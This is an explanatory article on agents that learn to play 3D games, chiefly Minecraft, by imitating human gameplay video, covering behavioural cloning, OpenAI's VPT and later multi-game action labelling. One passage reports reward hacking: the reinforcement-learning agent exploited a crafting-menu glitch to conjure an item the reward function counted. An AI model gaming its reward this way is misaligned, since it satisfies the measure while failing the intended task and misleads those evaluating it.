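# Learning to act from gameplay video: agents for 3D worlds trained by imitating human players

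## What does it mean to learn to act from gameplay video?

Some computer programs learn to play video games by imitating recordings of human players. Such a program, usually a neural network, receives the picture on the screen and produces the key presses, mouse movements or gamepad inputs a human player would give. Researchers had tried this on a small scale for years before Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent for OpenAI on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a single NVIDIA model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

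These programs are also of interest outside games. Researchers call them embodied agents because, like robots, they act from a position inside a physical or simulated world, and their actions change what they see next. An agent that can cross a 3D landscape, handle objects and work on one task for twenty minutes does in simulation much of what people want from a robot. The mouse and keyboard it uses also operate most other computer programs.

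### The basic terms

Minecraft is a 3D game set in a world of blocks that players dig up, collect and build with. Almost everything a player makes starts with wood. To get some, the player walks up to a tree, aims at the trunk and holds down the attack button for about three seconds, until a block of the trunk breaks off as a log.

We can divide that scene into steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step, the player sees one frame of the game, the *observation* $o_t$, and takes an *action* $a_t$, which is everything the player does in that step (keys held, buttons held, distance the mouse moved). For most of the chopping, the player just holds attack and keeps the mouse still. A *policy* is a function that takes what the agent has seen so far and gives a probability to each action it could take next. In these systems, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, written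 $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$. Its input includes no later frames, because in play it has to act before they exist. To test the policy, researchers connect it to the game. The policy picks an action, the game draws the next frame, and this repeats until the episode ends. One such run is called a *rollout*.

*Behavioural cloning* trains the policy to predict what a human did. For each frame of a recording, training compares the policy's probabilities with the action the player took, and adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

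$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the negative log-likelihood of the human's action. Suppose the player held attack at some frame. That frame adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave the action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The formula has no term for wood. The policy gets better at chopping trees only because the people in the recordings chopped trees, and it also learns their detours and mistakes.

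The policy should output probabilities rather than a single best guess. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) first trained their network to predict one mouse movement, penalising it by the squared distance from the human's. Where players could go left or right, the network aimed for the middle, because that minimises the squared error. It did better when it instead assigned probabilities to a fixed set of mouse movements, finely spaced for small adjustments and coarsely spaced for large turns.

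*Reinforcement learning* does not need recordings of human play. The agent plays, earns a reward when something good happens, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. In a Minecraft task from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), the agent earns one point for each log it collects, up to 64.

The two methods can be combined. *Pretraining* trains a model on a large, broad dataset, such as videos of people playing Minecraft in many different ways. *Fine-tuning* continues training from those weights on something narrower, either a small dataset, such as an hour of expert tree-chopping, or a specific goal, such as reinforcement learning with a reward for collecting logs.

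### Why trial and error stalls at the first log

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a success that has happened at least once. With Minecraft's ordinary controls, breaking one block of a trunk takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and letting go of the button partway loses the progress. Baker and colleagues considered an untrained policy that already faces the tree and attacks with probability one half at each step. Its chance of getting the log in a given run of 60 steps is

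$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{-19}$$

Playing without a break at 20 actions a second, such a policy would take about 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log. Until then it receives no reward, so training does not make it more likely to hold the button.

An attack probability of one half represents a policy that knows nothing, and the result depends heavily on this choice. A policy that attacks with probability 0.9 succeeds about once in 560 runs, and at 0.99 it succeeds more often than not. This is the best argument for starting from imitation. People facing a tree hold the attack button down, and a policy that has learned only this habit succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

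Baker and colleagues also ran the experiment, rewarding agents for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to get one. The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but went no further.

Earlier Minecraft researchers got around the problem by giving their agents a shortcut that stood for a whole series of attacks, or by letting them act less often. That makes exploration easier, but the agent no longer plays through the controls that people use, so recordings of people fit it less well. Enough computing power also helps: one reinforcement-learning agent mastered the strategy game Dota 2 with over 10,000 years of simulated play. Few games run fast or cheaply enough for that. Someone also has to extract a reward signal from each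 game, which is why, as *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) points out, reinforcement learning typically produces an agent for a single game.

### The missing actions

Behavioural cloning avoids the exploration problem, but it needs data that pairs what the player saw with what the player did. The web has a vast supply of gameplay video. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video and estimated that they could collect more than a million. Hardly any of it includes the player's inputs, because recording software saves the picture that the game draws but not the key presses.

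The imitation loss cannot be computed without the player's action $a_t$. Language models avoid this problem because the next word in a text serves as the training target. The next frame of a video can serve the same purpose, so a network can learn from video what tends to happen next, but it cannot learn from the frames alone which button makes it happen. Chess, Go and StarCraft are exceptions because online platforms for those games keep records of the moves.

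Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) write in *Pixels to Keys* that labeling gameplay video by hand is practically impossible at scale, and rough arithmetic supports them. An hour of play at 20 frames a second is 72,000 frames. When Baker's team paid workers to do a much easier job, sorting still images from Minecraft videos into three categories, they estimated five seconds an image. At that pace, labeling one hour of play would take 100 hours.

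Even a patient labeller would get some frames wrong, because the screen does not always show which controls the player is using. A player pressed against a tree trunk sees the same picture whether they hold the forward key or release it. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a car that steers while scraping along a wall. They also mention inertia, which keeps the view moving after the player releases the controls.

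The remaining option is to record new play and log the inputs from the start. Researchers do this, but they have collected far less than the web holds. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,028 hours from 42 games, some recorded by the team and some taken from public datasets. That is less than 2 percent of the hours that OpenAI's search found for Minecraft alone. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording a dataset as large as their web collection would cost millions of dollars. Much of the work since 2022 has therefore tried to recover the missing actions, either by inferring them from the frames or by reading them from the controller displays that some streamers show on screen.

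### Why games

Yue and colleagues call games a "cheap, safe, and quantifiable environment". If an agent walks into lava, the only loss is the time it takes to restart. Modern 3D games are also demanding in ways that matter outside games. The player sees only part of the scene, has to react quickly, and has to work towards goals many minutes away. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent ordered to approach a building, scout the entrance, fight the enemy there and then fall back to cover. It may fight well and still fail because it keeps chasing an opponent when it should retreat.

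A farming game, a shooter and a spreadsheet all take input from the same keyboard and mouse, so one network with one set of outputs can learn from all of them. People already use that interface to play, so researchers can record them without altering the game. But the same key can do different things in different games. The W key walks a character forward in a shooter and accelerates a car in the racing game Trackmania, so the policy has to infer from the picture what the key does.

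Most papers in this field make their case by comparison with robots. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, observes that language models could learn from huge amounts of existing text, while no comparable public stock of robot data exists. The usual way to produce robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while cameras and sensors record it, so every hour of data ties up a robot and an operator. *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026), a news report on the hidden costs of robot data in China, gives market prices of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for teleoperation and 100 to 200 for portable devices that need no robot. It puts the cost of producing video from a camera that a person wears at as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour, which processing roughly doubles.

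For *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 14 people recorded 335 hours of desktop play in one month. DROID, a robot dataset of comparable size, took 50 collectors at 13 institutions a full year. These figures don't measure how useful an hour of each kind of data is to a robot, and an hour of real gripping and lifting is surely more useful.

Physical data is also becoming less scarce. The robotics company Generalist announced in April 2026 that it had trained a model on more than half a million hours of physical activity, over twelve times the size of the NitroGen dataset. It gathered the data with low-cost devices that people wore, and the base model used no robot data. About one hour of robot data per task then brought the average success rate on several simple tasks to 99 percent. Games are therefore no longer the only source of data on this scale, but they keep two advantages. Gameplay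 video already exists and is free to watch, whereas Generalist had to design hardware and ship it around the world. Practice also takes far less time and labor in a game, which can be reset in seconds. 喻 reports on an evaluation of robot models, with 20 trials of each task, that occupied dozens of people and around a hundred robots in two shifts for two months.

### Work before 2022

Behavioural cloning is older than its use in games. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on imitating Quake players, cites ALVINN as an early neural example, a network for an autonomous land vehicle that Dean Pomerleau published in 1988. Early efforts in video games were small. The researchers usually recorded themselves, and because playing at low resolution was dull, they collected only about one to five hours of play. The agents trained on these recordings had limited skill.

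MineRL was an attempt to fix the shortage for one game. Guss and colleagues opened a public Minecraft server, asked players for consent, and had them install a plugin that recorded all traffic between the player's copy of the game and the server. The team could reconstruct each player's view and actions from that traffic, at 20 samples per second. The first release held more than 500 hours of play and 60 million observation-action pairs, across six kinds of task. Players received in-game currency for taking part.

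The team then compared methods on the simplest tasks. In Treechop, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe. In Navigate, it must reach a spot about 64 blocks away using a compass. The sparse version of Navigate rewards the agent only on arrival, while the dense version rewards every step closer. DQN and A2C are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Treechop | Navigate, sparse | Navigate, dense |
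|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.8 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| A2C | 2.6 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| DQN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| DQN with human demonstrations | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Human median | 64 | 100 | 164 |

On the tree-chopping task, reinforcement learning did no better than random actions after about 12 million frames, even though the axe and a reduced set of ten actions made the task far easier than the 60-attack version. Cloning collected ten times as much wood, though the amount varied very widely between episodes. In the last column, where the reward marked progress at every step, DQN beat cloning by a factor of ten, and DQN with demonstrations did better still. Imitation helps most where the reward is rare, and these results were an early hint that imitation and reinforcement learning should be combined.

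Pearce and Zhu worked on a harder game, the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. It ran at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics card, while the 1990s shooter Doom ran at 7,000 on a single processor, so it was too slow for reinforcement learning on a massive scale. They also had no access to players' inputs. Their script joined public servers as a spectator, followed whichever player was doing best, and saved 16 screenshots a second along with that player's position, speed, direction of view and ammunition, which the game exposes. They wrote rules to infer the player's actions from this data. If the ammunition count fell, the player had fired. Movement keys were harder to infer, because a player also slows down after bumping into something, taking damage or switching to a heavy weapon.

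This gave Pearce and Zhu 95 hours of noisy data for pretraining. For fine-tuning on the main game mode, they recorded 3.3 hours of clean play by a strong human. Against the game's own medium-difficulty bots, the pretrained agent scored 2.2 kills a minute and the fine-tuned one 3.7, compared with 3.5 for a casual human player and 7.8 for a strong one. They estimated that without the noisy data they would have needed around 20 hours of clean recordings to match what the pretrained agent reached with two. The agent did much worse on three maps it had never seen, scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 kills a minute. Ten minutes of recordings from each map raised that to between 0.7 and 1.0.

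The agent also played like a person, which was part of the aim. It paused in the middle of a turn as if its mouse had reached the edge of the pad, and it sometimes shot at chickens. It forgot enemies as soon as they stepped behind cover. Pearce and Zhu also worried about two known weaknesses of cloning. A clone can hardly surpass the players it copies, and small errors can lead it into situations that don't appear in any recording.

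The rules used to recover players' actions in Counter-Strike worked only because the game gives spectators access to a player's remaining ammunition and speed. Videos on the web contain only the frames.

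## How did OpenAI's Video PreTraining learn to play Minecraft?

Web videos of Minecraft don't include a record of the player's actions, so Baker and colleagues first paid a small group of people to play while software recorded their inputs. They used these recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from the frames. They ran the network over about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy on the video and the inferred actions. The method is called Video PreTraining, or VPT. In 2022, after two further rounds of training, the policy became the first agent known to craft a diamond pickaxe, one of the hardest tools in the game to make.

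### Recording people at play

The team advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and picked ten applicants at random. The job paid $20 an hour, and the advertisement said no Minecraft experience was necessary. Each contractor installed a modified copy of the game that recorded the screen and all mouse and keyboard input 20 times a second.

At first the team asked the contractors only to play survival mode as they normally would. In survival mode the player starts with nothing and has to find or make everything. Later the team also set specific tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible or building a simple house in ten minutes. The paper's results use about 4,500 hours of recordings, which cost around $90,000. The network that infers actions trained on 1,962 of those hours, a mix of ordinary play and wood collecting.

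All the networks received frames of 128 by 128 pixels. Smaller frames save computing time, and this was the smallest size at which the team could still make out the items in the game's menus.

### Inferring the actions

An *inverse dynamics model* is a network that infers which action a player took from the frames before and after it. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to make this sum small:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\phi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

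This looks almost the same as the loss for behavioural cloning, but a policy choosing the action $a_t$ receives only the frames up to $o_t$, while the inverse dynamics model receives the whole clip up to its last frame $o_T$. The inverse dynamics model can therefore use later frames that show what the action did.

When a player running through a forest presses E to open the inventory, the frame at that moment shows trees, which give a policy little evidence for predicting the key press. The inverse dynamics model also receives the next frame, in which the inventory is open, so it can infer that the player pressed E. It can infer mouse movements in the same way. If the whole scene shifts to the right between two frames, the player turned left.

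Baker and colleagues expected an inverse dynamics model to need far less data than a policy, because a key has the same effect for every player but players differ in what they decide to do next. The inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy trained on the same recordings.

OpenAI chose to use human recordings in response to an older method. In 2018, Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone trained an inverse dynamics model on the agent's own play. The model then labelled videos, the agent learned from them, and its new play was used to train the model again. In Minecraft, that loop could easily stall. An agent that has never used a furnace supplies no examples of furnace use, so the model labels those scenes badly and the agent doesn't learn from them. Human recordings can supply such examples because players reach most parts of the game without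 help.

The model worked on 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer combined each frame with the two before it and the two after it, and the team found this layer extremely important. Later layers could use all 128 frames. For each key, the model gave a probability that the player was pressing it. For the mouse, it chose among 11 sizes of horizontal movement and 11 sizes of vertical movement.

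Near the end of a clip, the model has few later frames to use. The team therefore moved the 128-frame window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the predictions for the middle 64. Except at the start and end of a video, every label had at least 1.6 seconds of gameplay on either side.

On contractor recordings held back from training, the model got 90.6 percent of key presses right, and its predictions accounted for 97 percent of the variation in mouse movement ($R^2$ = 0.97). These are good scores, but the contractors recorded with fixed graphics settings, while the players in the web videos chose their own. The team could not measure accuracy on the web videos, where it mattered, because nobody knows those players' true inputs.

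OpenAI measured the quality of the labels indirectly, by how well policies trained on them played. It trained several inverse dynamics models on increasing amounts of contractor data, had each one label the same set of early-game web videos, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the labels came from a model trained on less than ten hours of data, the policies crafted nothing. With 50 hours, they made crafting tables. The crafting rate rose quickly up to about 100 hours and then levelled off, and the remaining differences were probably due to noise.

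With more data, the policies' crafting plateaued even though the inverse dynamics models kept getting more accurate. Baker and colleagues concluded that they could have got most of their results with a hundred hours of recordings, which cost $2,000. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the whole pipeline to check. The policies in this test made only a few simple items, and label errors that did no harm there might matter more for harder skills such as smelting iron.

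### From 270,000 hours to 70,000

The team collected web videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" in several languages. They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned things such as game consoles, multiplayer games or time-lapse, which left about 270,000 hours.

Much of the video was still unsuitable because it showed other game modes or had a logo, a subscribe button or the player's face in a corner of the screen. The team had five online workers sort 8,800 still images by whether they showed survival mode and whether anything covered the picture, at a cost of $320. The team then converted each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, an existing OpenAI network, and trained a simple classifier on these lists and the workers' labels.

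The classifier then checked three frames from every second of video. The team kept videos in which at least 80 percent of the frames were clean, and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds or longer. About 70,000 hours remained, roughly a quarter of the footage they had found.

Baker and colleagues filtered the video mainly to save computing, and thought that a large enough network might have learned well from the unfiltered video. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they also report tests in which cleaning the data helped.

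### Training the policy

The inverse dynamics model went through the clean video and produced an action for every frame. Such a label is a *pseudo-label*, because a model produced it and nobody recorded it from the player. The policy then trained by ordinary behavioural cloning, with pseudo-labels in place of recorded actions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

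In the expression on the right, each target action $a_t$ comes from the inverse dynamics model (IDM), which takes the whole clip as input. The policy predicts that action from only the frames up to $o_t$, so it can play the game live. The IDM's actions are pseudo-labels, and the loss treats wrong ones the same as correct ones.

The policy had almost the same architecture as the inverse dynamics model, without the parts that use later frames. It also needed a different kind of output, because the inverse dynamics model predicts each key separately. Suppose that in some situation half of all players move forward while attacking, and the other half move left while dropping an item. A policy that decides on each key independently can only learn to press each of the four keys half the time, so it will often attack and drop an item at once, which no player did.

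The team wanted the policy to choose among whole combinations of keys, but twenty buttons and all the mouse movements give about 120 million combinations, which is far too many. They left out combinations that make no sense, such as forward with back, and moved the exact mouse movement to a separate output, which left 8,641 combinations. (The paper's figure is 8,461, but its formula, $3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1$, equals 8,641.) If the chosen combination includes moving the mouse, the second output picks one of 121 movements.

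The final policy had 0.5 billion weights. Its training made 30 passes through the 70,000 hours of video, skipping the steps in which the player did nothing, and took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Training the inverse dynamics model took four days on 32 processors of a newer type.

### What the policy could do on its own

In a *zero-shot* test, a model attempts a task it was not specifically trained for. Baker and colleagues ran the pretrained policy in survival mode 2,500 times, for an hour each, and counted what it collected and made.

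The model learned a range of behaviors without being rewarded for any of them. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks, and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. Crafting requires opening a menu and moving items with the mouse. The model also swam, hunted animals and ate the meat, killed zombies at night, and took items from chests in villages. It even learned pillar jumping, in which the player repeatedly jumps and places a block underfoot to gain height.

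But the policy did most of these things rarely. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. A proficient player starting with nothing needs about 50 seconds to make one. The policy did not go on to make tools.

Lack of skill explains some of the gap, and the training data probably explains some of it too. The policy copied whatever players in the videos were doing, and much of the web footage shows people who made their first crafting table long ago. The test started the policy at the beginning of a game, which was a small part of its training data. The team also had no good way to direct it to make a crafting table, since it took no instructions and a trial with the videos' captions steered it only weakly.

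### Fine-tuning on two smaller datasets

To improve the policy's play in the opening minutes, the team next fine-tuned it by behavioural cloning on two datasets separately and compared each version with the pretrained policy.

The team built one dataset from the web videos already in use, keeping the first five minutes of each video whose description suggested a new game with phrases such as "episode 1" or "from scratch". The other dataset, which cost about $8,000, consisted of new recordings of contractors building a basic house from wood, sand and dirt in a fresh world.

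| | Early-game web videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | about 3,000 hours | about 420 hours |
| Action labels | pseudo-labels | recorded inputs |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks made | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New skills | none | wooden and stone tools |

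The house-building data helped much more, though there was less of it. Many contractors began by making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone with it, and the fine-tuned policy learned to do the same. Proficient players take a median of 2.3 minutes, or about 2,790 actions, to make stone tools.

If the 213-fold increase is measured from the 0.19 crafting tables an hour in the zero-shot test, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 an hour, which is seven times as many as the contractors made and more than any player needs. Much of the increase probably came from the policy more closely copying the start of a game, when people make crafting tables, so it is weaker evidence that the policy played better.

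Fine-tuning on the house-building data also let the policy adjust to how the game looked in testing, because the contractors had recorded their play in the same version. Baker and colleagues found signs of this when they compared networks of different sizes, all trained on the web video. Without fine-tuning, a network of 71 million weights played better than the one with 0.5 billion, and even made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the larger network played better. The team suspected that the larger networks had learned more of the visual quirks of web video and could quickly unlearn them.

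### How much data the policy needed

Baker and colleagues argued that the contractors' recordings were far more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for training a policy directly. They tested this by training policies on amounts of data ranging from 1 hour to the full 70,000 hours. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours used the contractors' recordings and true inputs, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more used pseudo-labelled web video.

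The policies got better at collecting wood, mining and crafting when they were pretrained on more video. Without fine-tuning, only those pretrained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After the team fine-tuned every policy on the house-building recordings, the one pretrained on all 70,000 hours made crafting tables and wooden tools at rates orders of magnitude higher than before, and it was the only one to make stone tools.

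These results support the team's argument. A policy trained on a thousand hours of perfectly labeled recordings did not make a crafting table on its own, while an inverse dynamics model trained on about twice as many hours made 70,000 hours of video usable as training data.

The evidence that more video led the agent to make stone tools is weaker, because the last step of the experiment increased both the amount of video and the size of the network. To save computing, the team used networks of 71 million weights for every amount of data except the largest, where they used the 0.5-billion-weight policy. The larger network also performed better after fine-tuning, so the stone tools may be due as much to its size as to the additional video.

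### Practising for a diamond pickaxe

After imitation learning, the policy could get as far as making stone tools. The team then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world.

Each step depends on earlier ones. The player turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, then uses these to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe. Only an iron pickaxe or better can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe. A player who dies drops everything they are carrying.

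The team rewarded every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, giving 1 point for wood and stone items, 2 for items involving coal, 4 for iron items and 8 for diamond items. For items needed in bulk, they divided the points by the quantity, so each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20 of a point. Everything up to and including the iron pickaxe added up to 24 points. Beyond that, each diamond earned 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on how many counted.

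Even this detailed reward could mislead the agent. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to the next reward is to dig straight down for cobblestone. But this leaves its crafting table on the surface, and it needs the table to make a stone pickaxe. A sensible player picks up the table first, which takes a few seconds and earns no reward.

The agent practised for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or about 230,000 hours, more than three times the length of the web dataset. This took six days, while more than 56,000 processors ran the game and 80 graphics processors did the training. To reduce computation, the team used a smaller policy with 248 million weights.

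#### The penalty for drifting away

Reinforcement learning can erase skills learned in pretraining. The pretrained policy had learned from many videos of people using furnaces, so its weights probably held some ability to smelt iron. But that ability brings the agent no reward until it has a pickaxe, stone, ore and fuel. Until then, training changes the same weights to make the agent better at getting logs and planks, and the unused skill may be gone by the time the agent could use it. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

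Baker and colleagues protected these skills by keeping a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, $\pi_{pt}$, and adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the new policy $\pi_\theta$ moved away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_{pt}(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{pt}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}$$

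The sum is over all possible actions $a$, and $o$ is what the agent has seen. The coefficient $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

Suppose that, in front of a furnace, the pretrained policy opens it with probability 0.1. If the new policy raises that probability to 0.3, the divergence is 0.12. If it lowers it to 0.001, the divergence is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty is therefore small when the agent does more of something that people do, but large when it stops doing it altogether.

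The penalty also replaced the usual way of getting an agent to explore. Most reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for random behaviour, so that an agent tries many things when it doesn't know what to do. In Minecraft, acting randomly almost never gets the agent even one log. With the penalty, an agent that has no reason to prefer one action over another does roughly what a human player might do.

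If the coefficient $\rho$ was too high, the agent could not improve on the pretrained policy, and if it was too low, the agent forgot its skills. The team started $\rho$ at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05 percent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.03.

Baker and colleagues also trained an agent without the penalty, using the best of five learning rates to make the comparison fair. It stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It could collect logs and craft planks, sticks and crafting tables, as its starting policy already could, but it never learned to get a fifth item. They attributed this to forgetting, which fits the pattern, though they did not test for it directly.

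Other work makes that interpretation more likely. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that fine-tuned agents often get worse in the parts of a game they don't visit early in fine-tuning. Using standard methods for preserving skills, they raised the best neural-network score in one scenario of the dungeon game NetHack from 5,000 points to over 10,000. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, also use a KL penalty to keep their Minecraft agent close to a policy trained by imitation.

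#### How far the agents got

An agent that started with random weights earned almost no reward, while one that started from the pretrained policy reached about 13 points. The second agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never smelted an ingot, probably because the pretrained policy was so unlikely to do so that there were no successes to reinforce. The best agent started from the policy fine-tuned on early-game web videos and reached 25 points.

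That choice of starting point is a little surprising, since the policy fine-tuned on house-building had been much better at crafting. In a preliminary comparison, the house-building policy improved faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and showed signs of learning to smelt.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour co-written by Jeff Clune of the VPT team, gives another reason why the agent that started from the pretrained policy got stuck. The agent found a glitch in the recipe menu that let it make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by clicking on the item and closing the menu at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the early-game policy did not get stuck this way, perhaps because it had a stronger habit of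 crafting things properly.

Dharna and colleagues say the agent failed to learn even the first steps towards a pickaxe, but the results in the 2022 paper show it mining iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. Their account may come from an earlier or different run.

For a human comparison, the team asked contractors to make a diamond pickaxe in 20 minutes. The human figures below are apparently based on what the contractors had after ten minutes.

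| Item obtained in an episode | Best agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent was better than the contractors at getting an iron pickaxe, and both went on to find diamonds about a quarter of the time after getting one. Four out of five contractors who found diamonds also made a diamond pickaxe, but the agent did so only about one time in eight. It may have run out of time or found fewer than the three diamonds it needed. The reward may also have played a part, because three more diamonds earned as many points as a diamond pickaxe.

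Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. That seems fair for this test, but the test favoured the agent, which had practised for 230,000 hours under a ten-minute limit, whereas the contractors were pacing themselves for 20 minutes. Because of the cost, the team trained each agent only once, so the paper does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

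This was still far better than earlier agents, which had found diamonds in about 0.1 percent of 15-minute episodes, and only with simplified controls. The VPT agent had also learned some expert habits, such as searching caves, digging in efficient patterns, and burning old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the policy better at some things and worse at others. In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested VPT policies from before and after that stage on short Minecraft tasks. After reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded more often at crafting (55 percent against 41) and smelting (20 against 5), skills that had earned reward in the pickaxe training. It was worse at mining particular blocks (25 against 33) and at killing animals and monsters (28 against 44). Each task had only about 30 trials, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

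### What later work changed

Later agents have outdone VPT in Minecraft with less human data, less practice in the game, or neither recorded actions nor rewards. Hafner and colleagues trained an agent that obtained diamonds by learning from recorded play alone and practising inside a learned simulation of the game. It far surpassed VPT's imitation-only agent with a hundredth of the data. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that makes an iron pickaxe without any recorded actions or rewards. It follows the predictions of a video model and learns from its own attempts which actions produce which changes on the screen, much as Torabi, Warnell and Stone had proposed in 2018. The video model keeps the agent heading towards useful parts of the game, which the older method struggled to do.

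General-purpose AI models can now get further in the game using a different method. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), the agents killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, by writing short programs that controlled their characters. They did not use the screen or keyboard, so their success does not show that a policy could do the same through the controls people use.

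The idea behind VPT's inverse dynamics model has outlasted the model itself, which could label only Minecraft video, as Choi and colleagues point out.

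## Where do the missing actions come from in other games?

For Minecraft, 100 hours of recordings might have been enough to train the labelling network. At that rate, training a separate network for each of a thousand games would take 100,000 hours of recorded play, or about $2 million in wages. Researchers who want one policy to play many games have therefore looked for cheaper labels. Some trained a single inverse dynamics model on a mixture of games. Others extracted the inputs from videos that show the player's controller on screen, or collected recordings from people whose software logs what they press. A few used no real actions for most of the training and had a network learn its own code for actions instead.

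### One inverse dynamics model for many games

Choi and colleagues trained their model, the Generalist-IDM, on 259 hours of recorded play from 20 games, including the shooter Apex Legends, the driving game Euro Truck Simulator 2 and the farming game Stardew Valley. They started from InternVL3-1B, an existing model with a billion weights that takes images and text and produces text. They converted the recordings into a text-like format, in which each key press, key release and mouse movement is an *event* with a time attached, such as "spacebar released at 2.00 seconds". Video frames are events too, so each recording becomes one long sequence of pictures and inputs.

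VPT's model predicted an action for every twentieth of a second, even when the player touched nothing. The Generalist-IDM produces an event only when it predicts that something happened, and it can place a key press between two frames. To label a video, it receives a frame and predicts events one at a time until one falls later than the next frame, then receives that frame and continues. Its input holds only about seven frames, or a third of a second of play, whereas VPT's model received 6.4 seconds of video at a much lower resolution.

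A model that receives pictures and inputs strictly in order is in the same position as a policy, because it has to predict a key press before any picture shows the effect. Choi and colleagues solved this by sliding the frames forward against the actions by an offset $\tau$. When the model predicts $a_t$, it already has the frames up to $\tau$ later:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t+\tau},\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

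During training, the earlier actions in this formula are the player's. During labelling, they are the model's own earlier predictions.

The team trained the model with five different offsets and tested each version on six of the 20 games. The mouse columns below give the correlation between predicted and true movement, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Offset | Mouse, horizontal | Mouse, vertical | Keyboard accuracy |
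|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.11 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 50 ms | 0.80 | 0.73 | 49% |
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.78 | 73% |
| 150 ms | 0.89 | 0.82 | 77% |
| 200 ms | 0.89 | 0.84 | 74% |

Without an offset, the mouse predictions are almost useless. An offset of one frame, or 50 milliseconds, fixes most of the problem, probably because turning the view shifts the whole picture at once. Key presses need a longer offset, since characters take a moment to speed up and menus to open. Choi and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds and called the differences beyond that minor, though 150 milliseconds did better on every average they report. A labeller works on finished video, so looking further ahead has no drawback.

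With the 100-millisecond offset, keyboard accuracy ranged from 61 percent in Minecraft to 86 percent in the arena shooter Brotato. The team also trained a separate specialist model on each game. The generalist was more accurate than the specialist on keyboard actions in all six games, though only barely in one. Each specialist had between 6 and 26 hours of recordings, so with that amount of data per game, training on several games worked better than training on one.

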